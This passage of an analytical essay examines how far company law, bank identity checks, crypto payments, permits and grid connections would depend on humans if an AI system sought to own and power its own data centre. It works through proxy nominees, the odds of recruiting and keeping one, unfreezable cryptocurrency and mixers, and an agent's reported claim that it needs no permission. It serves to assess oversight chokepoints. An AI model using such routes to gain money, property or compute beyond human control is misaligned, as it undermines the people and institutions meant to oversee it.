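The company had met New Zealand's requirement for a human director, and the authorities found her. But she could not tell them anything useful, and she could not have stopped the flight.

A *trustee* has stronger legal duties than most nominees. The trustee legally owns the property but must use it for a beneficiary, who can go to court if the trustee steals or neglects it. An AI cannot be a beneficiary in the usual sense because it cannot sue. The nearest precedent may be the trust for a pet, which American states allow and which a court can appoint a person to enforce. Many states also allow trusts for other purposes without a human beneficiary, often for up to 21 years. Somebody might try to set up such a trust for the upkeep of an AI system, but it would need two legal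 persons, a trustee and an enforcer, where a company might need only one. Alternatively, an AI-run company could be the beneficiary and sue in its own name.

A *front owner* holds the property as if it were their own. This takes the least paperwork and is the most dangerous for whoever is behind it. If the data-centre site is in a front owner's name, the county records list that person as the owner. Their creditors may be able to seize it, their spouse may claim a share in a divorce, and their children may inherit it.

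### How well do companies' sellers check?

Findley, Nielson and Sharman also measured how often the sellers of shell companies find out who their customers are. Standards from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, require that authorities be able to trace every company to its beneficial owner. Company registers seldom collected that information at the time, so identifying owners was largely the job of the *corporate service providers* who form companies for customers.

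Findley and colleagues invented 21 consultants from different countries and emailed providers in their names, asking for a company. Each message asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. Some of the supposed customers came from wealthy countries with little corruption, while others had profiles that should have worried a careful provider, such as work in government procurement in a very corrupt country. The researchers assigned the messages at random, so differences in the replies could be attributed to the messages. They reported 7,466 approaches to 3,773 providers in 182 countries.

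Providers did not ask for proper identification in 48 per cent of the replies, and did not ask for any identity documents in 22 per cent. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The suspicious profiles received fewer replies, but the providers who replied asked the apparently corrupt customers for certified documents less often than they asked the harmless ones.

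These percentages cover only providers who replied, and many did not. Nearly half the providers approached were American, so the totals reflect the United States more than a typical country. The researchers recorded what providers asked for by e-mail, and some might have asked for more before completing a sale. Even so, none of the 21 customers existed, so the experiment is a rough test of whether something that is not human could get a company by e-mail. It seems that providers quite often would not have asked for proof of identity.

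Checks can work, however. Findley and colleagues found that in several countries that license and inspect providers, the providers almost always asked for identity documents. Written rules matter much less. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the behaviour of 1,639 providers in 176 countries with the Task Force's grades for each country's laws. The grade for company ownership rules explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in providers' behaviour, and the grades for two related rules explained almost none.

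The team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of stricter laws, making 5,400 approaches to providers from a pool of more than 6,000. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reported early results showing no apparent improvement and possibly a decline.

A proper identity check gives investigators a real person's name and a copy of their passport, but it cannot establish that this person makes the decisions. If checks were good, an AI-run company would need a willing human, and the police could find that person.

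### The American retreat from ownership reports

The United States briefly tried to collect the names of companies' beneficial owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required most small companies to report these owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. A beneficial owner was anyone who owned at least a quarter of a company or had substantial control over it. A memberless LLC run by software might have had no such person to report.

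In March 2025, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners. On 11 August 2026, it announced that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information Americans had already submitted (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The rule took effect three days later (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). The duty now applies only to certain companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state, and they do not have to report American owners (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026).

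The Treasury argues that the reports burdened millions of law-abiding business owners and that ending them does not weaken national security. The change shows how quickly a requirement to name a human can be adopted and removed. In 2018, LoPucki gave a similar bill little chance of passing. Congress passed the act less than three years later, and about four years after that the Treasury removed most of its effect with a rule that needed no vote. Britain has been tightening its requirements, and new company directors there have had to verify their identity since November 2025.

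An American company run by an AI no longer has to file these reports, which removes one point at which somebody had to name a human. Its bank will still ask for a human's name, because it does its own identity checks.

### What a proxy changes

With a proxy, the AI still depends on people, but it can choose which ones. Suppose that 5,000 people could serve as the data-centre company's director, and that each has only a one in a thousand chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is

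1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3 per cent.

If the company instead needs approval from one particular official who is equally reluctant, its chance is 0.1 per cent. This difference is the best reason to think company law is a weak barrier. Thousands of refusals do little more than delay the AI, and the market for nominee directors suggests that the real share of willing people is well above one in a thousand. The calculation exaggerates a little, because people do not decide independently, and a single well-publicised prison sentence could frighten off most candidates at once.

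After finding a proxy, the company also has to keep one. A nominee who signs for fifteen dollars may reconsider after learning that the company owns a data centre, and could demand much more money, go to the police or try to sell the building. Prosecutors may also act first, as they did with the president of DocX, who went to prison over the falsely signed mortgage documents.

An AI has few remedies against a proxy who steals. If a front owner keeps the land, the AI cannot sue, and it has no rights of its own for a court to protect. The AI is better placed if a company owns the land, because the company can sue. But the director normally decides whether a company sues, and in this case the director is the thief. The members can appoint a new director, and if the only member is another LLC under the AI's control, that LLC can write to the bank to report the change. The bank would then have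 conflicting letters from the registered director and an LLC it had never heard of. It might well freeze the account until a judge settled the dispute, and the judge would want to know who was behind the LLC.

If the proxy has a 10 per cent chance each year of defecting, being arrested or taking the property, the chance of avoiding all three for ten years is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is illustrative, and good pay might lower the risk. The AI can also replace a director who resigns, but it may not be able to recover a site that the director has sold to an innocent buyer.

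A sole member can rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the company's profits, so Bayern did not simply recommend leaving a friendly founder in place. The 1,000 powerless members are safer for the AI because none of them can do that. But they cannot shut the company down either, since both powers come from control over the operating agreement. An AI with an ordinary proxy is subject to both powers.

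## Bank accounts and payments

A company with no human members or managers might be able to register in Delaware, but it probably couldn't open a bank account. American banks have to identify a living person behind almost every company they serve, and the tax authorities ask for one even earlier.

### How an American company opens an account

The International Trade Administration's *Banking Checklist* (2025) says that foreign businesses expanding into the United States usually form a company, get a tax number and then go to a bank. A state can process the formation papers within 24 to 48 hours. The company then sends Form SS-4 to the Internal Revenue Service to get its tax number, called an Employer Identification Number. If the officer who signs the form is an American citizen, the number can arrive immediately. For other signers, the International Trade Administration (2023) put the wait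 at two to three weeks.

Form SS-4 is the first point at which the law requires a human. On it, the applicant must name a "responsible party", the individual who ultimately controls the company. Government bodies are exempt, but a private company cannot name another company or a program.

*Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026) lists what a bank asks for: the EIN letter, the state's formation certificate, the operating agreement, photo identification for everyone who can sign, an e-mail address, and details of the beneficial owners. Chase similarly asks companies for identity documents, a tax number and formation papers. Some of these requirements are custom rather than law. For example, California does not require a one-member LLC to have a written operating agreement, but Arvanaghi's company, Meow, will not open an account without one, because it shows who can act for the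 business.

For its know-your-customer check, the bank needs little more than the company's name, address and tax number. It also applies two tests to the people behind the company. The ownership test covers every individual who owns at least 25 per cent. The control test covers "a single individual" with significant responsibility for running the company, according to the bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*.

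The ownership test may identify nobody. In Bayern's company with 1,000 powerless members, no member needs to own anything close to a quarter, and a memberless LLC has no owners. But the control test still requires one person to be named. If two LLCs owned each other, a bank tracing the owners would find only the two LLCs, and it would still ask which human was in charge.

FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) tells banks to obtain, verify and record the identities of a customer's owners. However, the Federal Register's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) allows a bank to take the customer's word for who the owners are, unless the bank knows something that casts doubt on the answer. A nominee such as Lu Zhang could therefore pass the bank's check.

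Once the account is open, the bank has to monitor it. Software compares payments with what the bank expects from such a business, staff look at the unusual ones, and the bank reports suspicious activity to FinCEN. No law requires a human on the customer's side to approve each payment. Under the account agreement of Increase (2026), a company that provides banking through software, a business must pass identity and ownership checks to open an account, but can then authorise others to use it.

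The human behind the company may also hear from the bank less often. Until February 2026, banks had to repeat the ownership check whenever a company opened another account. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) ended that requirement. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, banks still have to check again if they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or if their own risk procedures require it.

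| Step | Humans the law requires | Humans who are only customary |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents | In Delaware, a contact for the registered agent | A signatory named in the operating agreement |
| Tax number | A responsible party and a signer, who can be the same person | Someone to fill in the form |
| Check on the company | None | Someone to meet or telephone the bank |
| Beneficial owners | One person in control, and anyone who owns at least 25 per cent | Smaller owners, if the bank asks about them |
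| Payments | None | Someone to approve each one |
| Monitoring | A compliance officer at the bank | Someone at the company to answer questions |

One willing person can fill every legally required role on the company's side. Like any proxy, that person can turn against the AI, and can do so by calling the bank and asking it to close the account.

### Who stood behind Manfred?

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, a small project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed an American company. JBizNews identified the company as Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio, and reported ClawBank's statement that nobody had directly told Manfred to form it. ClawBank also said that Manfred had an EIN, a cryptocurrency wallet and a bank account with federal deposit insurance. Griffin (2026), in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, quoted ClawBank's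 developer, Justice Conder, who believed that no AI agent had done this before. Manfred posted "I do not need permission to exist" on X, according to da Costa, in *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*.

But BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), an otherwise enthusiastic article from a company that sells blockchain services, pointed out that Form SS-4 requires a human responsible party and that the bank needed somebody's identity documents. Either ClawBank gave a human's name, perhaps Conder's, or the application contained something the IRS would consider inaccurate.

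ClawBank has not said who the person was, only that the company operates within existing American rules on ownership and tax. The reports do not name the bank either. Zipp, a cryptocurrency listings site, describes ClawBank as software that relies on other companies to open accounts and handle compliance, so one of those companies probably ran the identity check.

The order of events is unclear. JBizNews reported that Manfred had claimed to have a bank account before it registered the company in Ohio. If so, the account must have been in another name at first, but BlockEden.xyz reported that the account was in the LLC's name. There may have been two accounts, or one of the reports may be wrong.

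Most likely, a person passed the identity check and the agent did the rest of the paperwork. That would still be an achievement, but Manfred would have had a person's permission. Unchained's *Two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian contract* reports ClawBank's later announcement that two of its incorporated agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo. If each company had a human responsible party, this was legally an ordinary deal between two small businesses that used software.

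### Five minutes at Meow

Meow, a San Francisco start-up, has been much more open about the human's role. It offers accounts through two insured banks, Cross River Bank and Grasshopper Bank. On 8 April 2026 it began letting AI agents open and operate accounts, and on 28 May Arvanaghi (2026) announced in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that agents could also form companies.

According to Meow's guide, the human beneficial owner completes the identity checks. The agent sends the owner a link, and the owner types in a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. Plaid, a separate company, verifies the identity and tells Meow the result. Arvanaghi called this "the one step that requires a human" and estimated that it takes about five minutes. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* contradicts the guide, reporting that an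 agent could complete the checks itself.

In *Form Your LLC in Claude*, written for Meow's website, Crawford (2026) described one complete run of forming a company and applying for a bank account. Crawford answered four questions from Anthropic's Claude, including who the beneficial owner was, and passed the identity check on a phone. Claude then filed the company papers in Delaware, applied for the EIN and submitted the bank application without further prompts. The partner bank reviewed the application before releasing an account number. Crawford warned that unusual ownership could lead to a closer review, but did not say whether a person at the bank had looked at this application.

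The identity behind a Meow account is the customer's, and the law requires that it be checked. By default, the customer also approves each payment the agent prepares. These approvals are a precaution, and the customer can switch them off and let the agent pay alone.

Arvanaghi suggested that every agent could have its own LLC and its own account. Each LLC would be a new customer, so the bank would have to run the ownership check each time. If one person stood behind 1,000 of these companies, the checks would take

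1,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 83 hours,

or about two working weeks. That is very little labour for 1,000 bank accounts. The more serious obstacle would be a compliance officer who noticed the same face on all of them.

### Banks that refuse

A bank can also be stricter than the law. In October 2026, *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that American banks were restricting outside AI agents because they worried about security and about who would pay for unauthorised transactions. *AI Agents Are Accessing U.S. Bank Accounts Without Their Approval* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that some agents appeared to have gone beyond their users' instructions. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) had already reported two industry leaders' warning that banks had not designed their fraud and identity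 controls for software that acts as the customer.

But an agent refused by JPMorgan can go to another bank. Yang, in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*, found smaller banks welcoming business that some of the largest were turning away. The payments company Ant International has also introduced a business account that agents can use within set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). An AI-run company needs only one willing bank, so competition could quickly remove the human steps that are merely customary. It will not remove the identity check, because smaller banks are under the same law. The investment fund Archetype, in *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, doubts that the Federal Reserve will recognise agents as financial actors in their own right any time soon.

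In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network warned that an AI could open an account remotely with an invented name and a fake passport image, or buy a ready-made company. Knobel proposed that at least one human be liable for every company, and that officials confirm this person's identity again whenever the company changes hands.

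False paperwork can be enough to open a bank account. *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings* (Pape, 2026) describes a group that altered or invented entries in a state business register and used them to open accounts at about 30 institutions. The scheme involved $11 million, and all eight people prosecuted pleaded guilty. If an AI used fabricated documents, there would be nobody to arrest, but the bank could still freeze the money.

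### A wallet needs only a key

A cryptocurrency wallet requires none of these checks. Its owner, or a program, picks a very large random number as the private key, and software calculates a public address from it. Anyone can send money to the address, but only someone with the key can send money out. Nobody asks for a name, and an AI could create thousands of wallets in a few seconds.

Cryptocurrency wallets are a real exception to dependence on permission. The exchange company Coinbase has released a tool to "give any agent a wallet", according to a headline quoted in White's *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*. White, a critic of the industry, responded with a mock instruction for such agents to send her all their money. If an agent obeyed an instruction like this, nobody could reverse the payment. An AI on a rented server also has to hide its wallet's key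 from the server's operator, who may be able to copy it and empty the wallet.

The wallet starts empty, and anything added to it is useful only if somebody will accept it as payment. Bitcoin's price changes too much for most businesses, so agents mainly use *stablecoins*, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. The issuer is a company with employees, and it can freeze the tokens at any address. Circle and Tether, the two largest issuers, have both done so. The GENIUS Act, passed in 2025, requires issuers of dollar stablecoins to have this ability and to obey lawful orders to use it. Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in this way.

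An AI also depends on humans to convert cryptocurrency into dollars. Exchanges have to identify their customers much as banks do. An AI could sell tokens privately for cash, but the buyer or a proxy would then have to deposit the cash in a bank. Conder told an interviewer that Manfred could move money between its cryptocurrency wallet and its bank account, so it would get dollars through that account, which is probably tied to a named person.

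Some sellers of server time, internet domains and freelance work accept cryptocurrency, which might be enough to keep a small AI system running. Cryptocurrency would be much less useful for running the 100-megawatt data centre. At full load, the centre would use 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $70 million at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. A utility owed that much will want ordinary money and a customer whose credit it can check, and the county will require property tax in dollars.

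### Payments between machines

Buying things online is awkward for agents even when they have money. Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce* describes how they have to read pages designed for people and imitate clicks, and how CAPTCHAs may block them. Several companies have therefore designed payment methods for software.

Coinbase introduced the x402 payment protocol in 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers reserved decades ago but websites hardly used. An agent requests data from a server, which returns a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment, usually in Circle's stablecoin USDC, and resends the request. The server, or a service working for it, checks the payment and delivers the data. Neither side needs an account with the other, and no human has to take part.

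The Miami Herald repeated figures of more than $600 million in x402 payments and nearly 500,000 active AI wallets by early 2026, or about $1,200 per wallet. x402 suits small purchases of data and computing. Most of the payments are in USDC, so Circle, which issues it, can still freeze an agent's money.

The card networks still require a bank account for payments by AI agents. In 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce. In both, the cardholder authorises an agent, and the network issues a token, a substitute card number that works only within the limits the cardholder has set. Visa later added a way for shops to tell approved agents from other bots. These schemes make a human's standing permission easier to use, but every token is linked to a cardholder whom a bank has identified.

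### Tornado Cash and software without an owner

Unlike stablecoins, exchanges and cards, Tornado Cash has no company in the middle that a government can give orders to. It is a program on Ethereum called a *mixer*, which hides where money came from. Users deposit fixed amounts, such as 1 or 10 ether, into a shared pool and keep a secret code. Later, they use the code to prove mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which, and withdraw the same amount to a new address. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to change the programs that run the main pools, and after that nobody could alter them or switch them off.

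On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury put the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The Treasury said that criminals had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen.

Companies whose services the mixer or its users relied on reacted almost at once. Circle froze the USDC at the listed addresses. GitHub removed the developers' code and suspended their accounts. The website went down, and companies that connect users to Ethereum blocked requests to the pools. Use of the mixer fell sharply, but the pools kept working for anyone who could reach them another way. Soon afterwards, somebody used them to send small amounts of ether to celebrities. The recipients, who included the television host Jimmy Fallon, could not refuse it.

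Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over the sanctions, with Coinbase's support. The sanctions law let the government block "property" in which a foreign person or organisation had an interest. A federal judge in Texas sided with the Treasury in 2023, but an appeals court reversed the decision in November 2024. It reasoned that an owner of property can keep others from using it, but nobody could keep anyone, including North Korean hackers, from using these Tornado Cash programs. The programs therefore belonged to no one and were not property that the Treasury could block. The court left it to Congress to change the law. In March 2025, the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list.

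The ruling covered only the programs that nobody could change. If someone can still alter a program or collect its profits, the government has a much better argument that the program is property. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges.

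For nearly three years, sanctions made Tornado Cash much harder to use but did not stop it. An AI could put ether into programs like this one, where no issuer or court could freeze it. The AI itself would be easier to reach, because a large model runs on chips that belong to someone, and a court can order the owner to switch them off.

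## Building permits and grid connection

An AI-run company can register in Delaware and keep its savings in ether, but its data centre has to be built in a particular county and connected to a particular utility's grid. The company could look for a director among thousands of people, whereas only one local government can rezone its land, and usually only one utility can connect the site. Hiring a human proxy is little help, because the people who must approve the project work for the local government or the utility.

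The table follows the 100-megawatt data centre through these approvals. The times are rough American ones, and several of the steps can overlap.

| Step | Who decides | Rough time | Usual cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Local planners or elected officials | A few weeks to more than a year | Public opposition |
| Environmental review | A state or federal agency, if a law requires a review | None to two years or more | Paperwork and lawsuits |
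| Air permit | The state or local air agency | A few months to more than a year | Paperwork, sometimes opposition |
| Building permit | Local building officials | Weeks to months, then inspections | Paperwork |
| Grid application and studies | The utility and the grid operator | Months to two years or more | Long queues and slow studies |
| Grid agreement | The utility, sometimes with a regulator | Months | Disputes over money |
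| Grid construction | The utility and its contractors | Two years or more for a new substation | Scarce equipment and skilled labour |
| Energisation | The utility or the grid operator | Days to weeks | Unfinished work, occasionally politics |

### Local and environmental permits

On land already zoned for data centres, the company can build "by right", which means officials must approve plans that meet written standards. Elsewhere it needs a rezoning or a special permit, which elected officials usually vote on after a public hearing. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, ended by-right approval for them in March 2025, so new ones there now need a vote.

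Software can already do some by-right checks. SolarAPP+, a tool from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, compares designs for rooftop solar panels with the building code and issues a permit at once if they pass. A county could in principle check data centre plans the same way, although they are far more complicated. Rezoning would be much harder to automate, because the council has to decide what it wants on the land. An AI could write the staff report, but residents elected the council members to vote on the rezoning.

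The building permit also requires a human on the company's side. A licensed engineer or architect has to seal the main drawings, and only a natural person can hold that licence. State boards forbid "plan stamping", which means sealing drawings that someone else prepared without the engineer's supervision. An engineer who sealed an AI's drawings without reading them would be doing much the same thing as the robo-signers, but with the added risk that an error could cause a roof to collapse.

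Many private data centres need no federal environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act applies when a project needs federal land, money or a federal permit, such as one to fill a wetland. Since 2023, the act has allowed two years for a full environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment, though agencies can extend both limits. California, New York and some other states have their own review laws. Opponents can sue over a poor review, which may delay a project for months more after the agency has approved it.

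The air permit is mostly for backup generators. The data centre would need 40 diesel generators of 2.5 megawatts each to cover its full load. Companies often accept a limit on running hours to keep emissions below the level at which the Clean Air Act requires a more demanding permit. The act gives the agency a year to decide on that permit once the application is complete.

Governments can change approval times without hiring more staff. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, ordered faster state reviews for data centres whose developers agree to bring new power supplies and pay their own grid costs. Utility Dive (2026) reported that the state will not consider other developers' applications until they have all their local permits. A campaigner who supported the order expected it to drive out speculators unwilling to spend five years on permits.

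### From application to energisation

In much of the United States, regional grid operators run the high-voltage network and the electricity market for many utilities. The largest, PJM, covers 13 states and the District of Columbia. *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) explains that PJM has no queue for large users and relies on utilities to report the demand they expect. A data centre in this region therefore applies to its local utility, which has its own procedures, and PJM then studies the effect on the wider network.

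Applying for a grid connection is cheap for a company of this size. Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, charges $10,000 to apply and takes a $100,000 deposit for studies. It adds $200,000 if the project needs a detailed simulation of rapid electrical disturbances, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)'s *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). The $310,000 total is less than 0.5 per cent of the $70 million our data centre would spend on electricity in a year. FERC, which regulates interstate transmission, accepted the deposits partly because they discourage speculative requests.

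Engineers then simulate the network with the data centre attached to check whether lines would overload, voltages would stay within limits and the system would recover from a fault. These studies prevent accidents. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a single power line in northern Virginia caused data centres using about 3,800 megawatts to drop off the grid, the largest such event in PJM's history. A good simulation could show that risk in advance. Many grid operators are already adopting AI software for these simulations, and machines may soon do most of them, but the utility still has to accept the results.

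The studies produce a list of upgrades, with costs and dates, and the parties then negotiate an agreement about who pays. Even very large customers have little choice of utility. Microsoft complained to FERC that two affiliated utilities had negotiated the terms for its Wisconsin data centres without consulting it. In Illinois, the developer PowerHouse Hillwood and the utility ComEd disagreed over the timing of a security deposit. The developer told FERC that ComEd responded by asking to cancel one agreement and cancelling another. An AI-run company in the same position could sue, as PowerHouse Hillwood did, but it could not switch to another utility for the same site.

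After approval, the utility may still have to build a substation and string new lines, and approval does not speed up the delivery of transformers. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported that shortages of skilled labour and equipment threaten even projects backed by big technology companies.

Finally, somebody has to approve switching on the power. In the summer of 2026, the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, paused new data-centre connections until the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, had audited the proposals. Requests to ERCOT totalled about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand it has ever recorded, and many were probably speculative or duplicates. But the pause also applied to 17 large users, mostly data centres, that had already passed a stability assessment and needed only approval to energise. ERCOT aimed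 to finish the audit by 10 December.

### How long the wait is

Data centres' waiting times for grid connections are poorly documented because there is no common queue. Developers in some regions wait as long as seven years, according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*. Electrical Contractor gives seven years as the average for a 100-megawatt connection, apparently in Virginia, but the figure seems to come from a market-research firm's reading of one utility's filings. Companies typically ask for power within two years, a source told Fortune (2026). The energy consultant Rob Gramlich told the magazine that utilities generally do not connect customers they cannot serve reliably, so a data centre may have to wait or accept a provisional connection.

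The records for power plants are much better, and they matter because the grid needs new plants to supply data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published its annual study of the connection queues in July 2026, and the American Public Power Association summarised it. The median plant that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years for it. Plants that began operating had taken more than five years from their first request. These figures cover different groups of plants, but they suggest that roughly two years of the wait come after the agreement, when the main work is financing and construction.

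Most plants in the queue for grid connection are never built. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13 per cent was running by the end of 2025, and 75 per cent had been withdrawn. Developers withdraw more than 40 per cent even after signing a connection agreement. A developer can therefore have permission to connect and still lack a buyer, a turbine or a loan.

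The wait may be getting shorter. Interconnection.fyi, which supplies data for the Berkeley study, put the median wait at 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years in 2025 (*Queues Are Healing*, 2026). But a typical plant in that group applied in about 2021, before FERC's latest queue reforms took effect in 2024, so the reforms can explain only part of the improvement. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform* that the trade group Advanced Energy United had found no evidence yet that operators were processing requests faster.

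### What FERC has changed

On 18 December 2025, FERC ruled that PJM's terms for *co-location*, in which a data centre connects on a power plant's side of the grid connection, were unjust and unreasonable. Troutman Energy Report (2025) explained that the terms were not clear or consistent enough. FERC told PJM to offer three new services: temporary power during upgrades, firm power up to an agreed limit, and power that PJM can interrupt.

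FERC largely upheld this order on 18 June 2026. It let customers reserve any amount of the interruptible service, including none. It also required equipment that keeps their use within the agreed limit, because fines alone might not be enough. A payment server that blocks orders above $20,000 works the same way. The delay in starting the services is mostly administrative. According to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026), PJM proposed to start them on 1 June 2029, partly because it needed to modify its market software, and FERC urged it to consider an earlier date.

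Also on 18 June, FERC ordered six grid operators either to justify their rules for large users or to propose better ones within 60 days. The orders cover new users of at least 50 megawatts that connect at more than 69 kilovolts, which would include our data centre. FERC wanted studies to take 60 to 90 days, costs to be public and flexible users to have suitable services. Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, expected the orders to shorten the queues eventually but have little immediate effect.

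In late July, PJM and its utilities asked for a 90-day pause to consult their members. FERC (2026) agreed on 14 August, moving the deadline from 17 August to 16 November. The other operators also got extensions. In October, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026).

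Five grid operators had filed their proposals with FERC by mid-November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study power plants and large users together in a single one-year review, while others concentrated on flexible demand, customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM's current projected time for the interconnection process is two years (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*). PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027.

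Customers disagree about whether this would help. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026), John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argued that the combined queue would slow both new power plants and new customers. PJM acknowledges that the speed of its project studies is the factor its planners can influence.

How much a faster study saves depends on when construction starts. Suppose that the studies for our data centre take two years and its substation takes three. If the utility orders equipment only after the studies, the reform cuts the total from

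2 + 3 = 5 years to 1 + 3 = 4 years.

If the company pays the utility to start ordering equipment on the first day, and the studies do not change the design, the total is three years with or without the reform. But the company could lose that money, because the studies might show that the site needs a different substation or cannot have the power at all.

Grid operators can also let customers connect before the upgrades are finished. Southwest Power Pool now lets large users take power when the grid has some to spare, for up to seven years, while they wait for a firm supply. This shortens the wait for customers that can reduce their demand at short notice, but it doesn't add any electricity at the hours when the grid is short.

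State and local governments, not FERC, decide where a data centre can be built, and states regulate most retail electricity sales. A federal order could halve the time for grid studies, but it would not overturn a local government's refusal to rezone a site.

### Data centres with their own power plants

A company can avoid much of this queue by generating its own electricity. By mid-2026, developers had plans for 189 gigawatts of gas power on data-centre sites, about twice as much as six months earlier, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). The analyst behind the figures said it was nearly impossible to tell which projects had a real chance of being built. PJM has also opened a fast track for power plants, but it accepts at most ten requests a year, and only from projects of at least 250 megawatts, according to Howland's *FERC approves PJM fast-track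 review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects* (2026).

Building a data centre next to an existing power plant can save the time needed to build a new plant, but the grid operator, PJM, still has to study the change if the plant stays on the grid. The plant's owner can instead disconnect from PJM and supply only the data centre. The data centre then needs no permission from the grid operator, but it has no backup from the grid when the plant stops for repairs.

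Generating power on site from gas replaces one set of approvals with another. The company needs a gas supply, turbines, and a stricter air permit than it would need for diesel generators that rarely run. The air permit seems the easiest of these to ignore, since a turbine produces just as much power without one.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, turned a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. It was running by September, about four months after work began. The local utility could initially supply only a small part of the power, and the Tennessee Valley Authority did not approve a 150-megawatt supply until November. The company filled the gap with gas turbines on trailers, for which it had no air permit.

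The county health department held that turbines on site for less than a year did not need a permit. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs, taken in March, that showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. The city's mayor said that only 15 were in use, but thermal images later that spring appeared to show 33 giving off heat. The surrounding neighbourhoods are mostly Black and have long had polluted air, and many residents objected.

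By then xAI had applied for a permit for 15 turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue. The county issued the permit on 2 July, about ten months after Colossus started running. Opponents appealed the permit.

The company repeated the approach for its second Memphis data centre, with turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators there treated turbines on trailers as mobile equipment that could run temporarily without a permit. In January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule on gas turbines that rejected this kind of exemption. Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines in March. In April, the NAACP sued in federal court over 27 turbines that it said had been running illegally.

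Memphis is probably the best example of how little institutions can slow an AI project. The turbines were running before they had permits, and the possible fines were small compared with the value of the project. The maximum federal penalty in 2025 was about $124,000 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation lasting a year. Colossus opened with 100,000 AI chips, which would have cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each. A court order to switch off the turbines would have done the project far more harm than the fine.

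But xAI had advantages that an AI-run company might lack. Its owner was famous and politically powerful, and local business leaders wanted the investment. The officials interpreted unclear rules in the company's favour. They might have been less patient with a company whose managers they could not identify. If they had decided to act against such a company, the sheriff could easily have found its turbines.

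### Refusals and moratoria

Other local governments have refused data centres outright. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. In December, the council of Chandler, also in Arizona, unanimously rejected another. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks opposition to data centres, estimated that local opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects between late March and June 2025.

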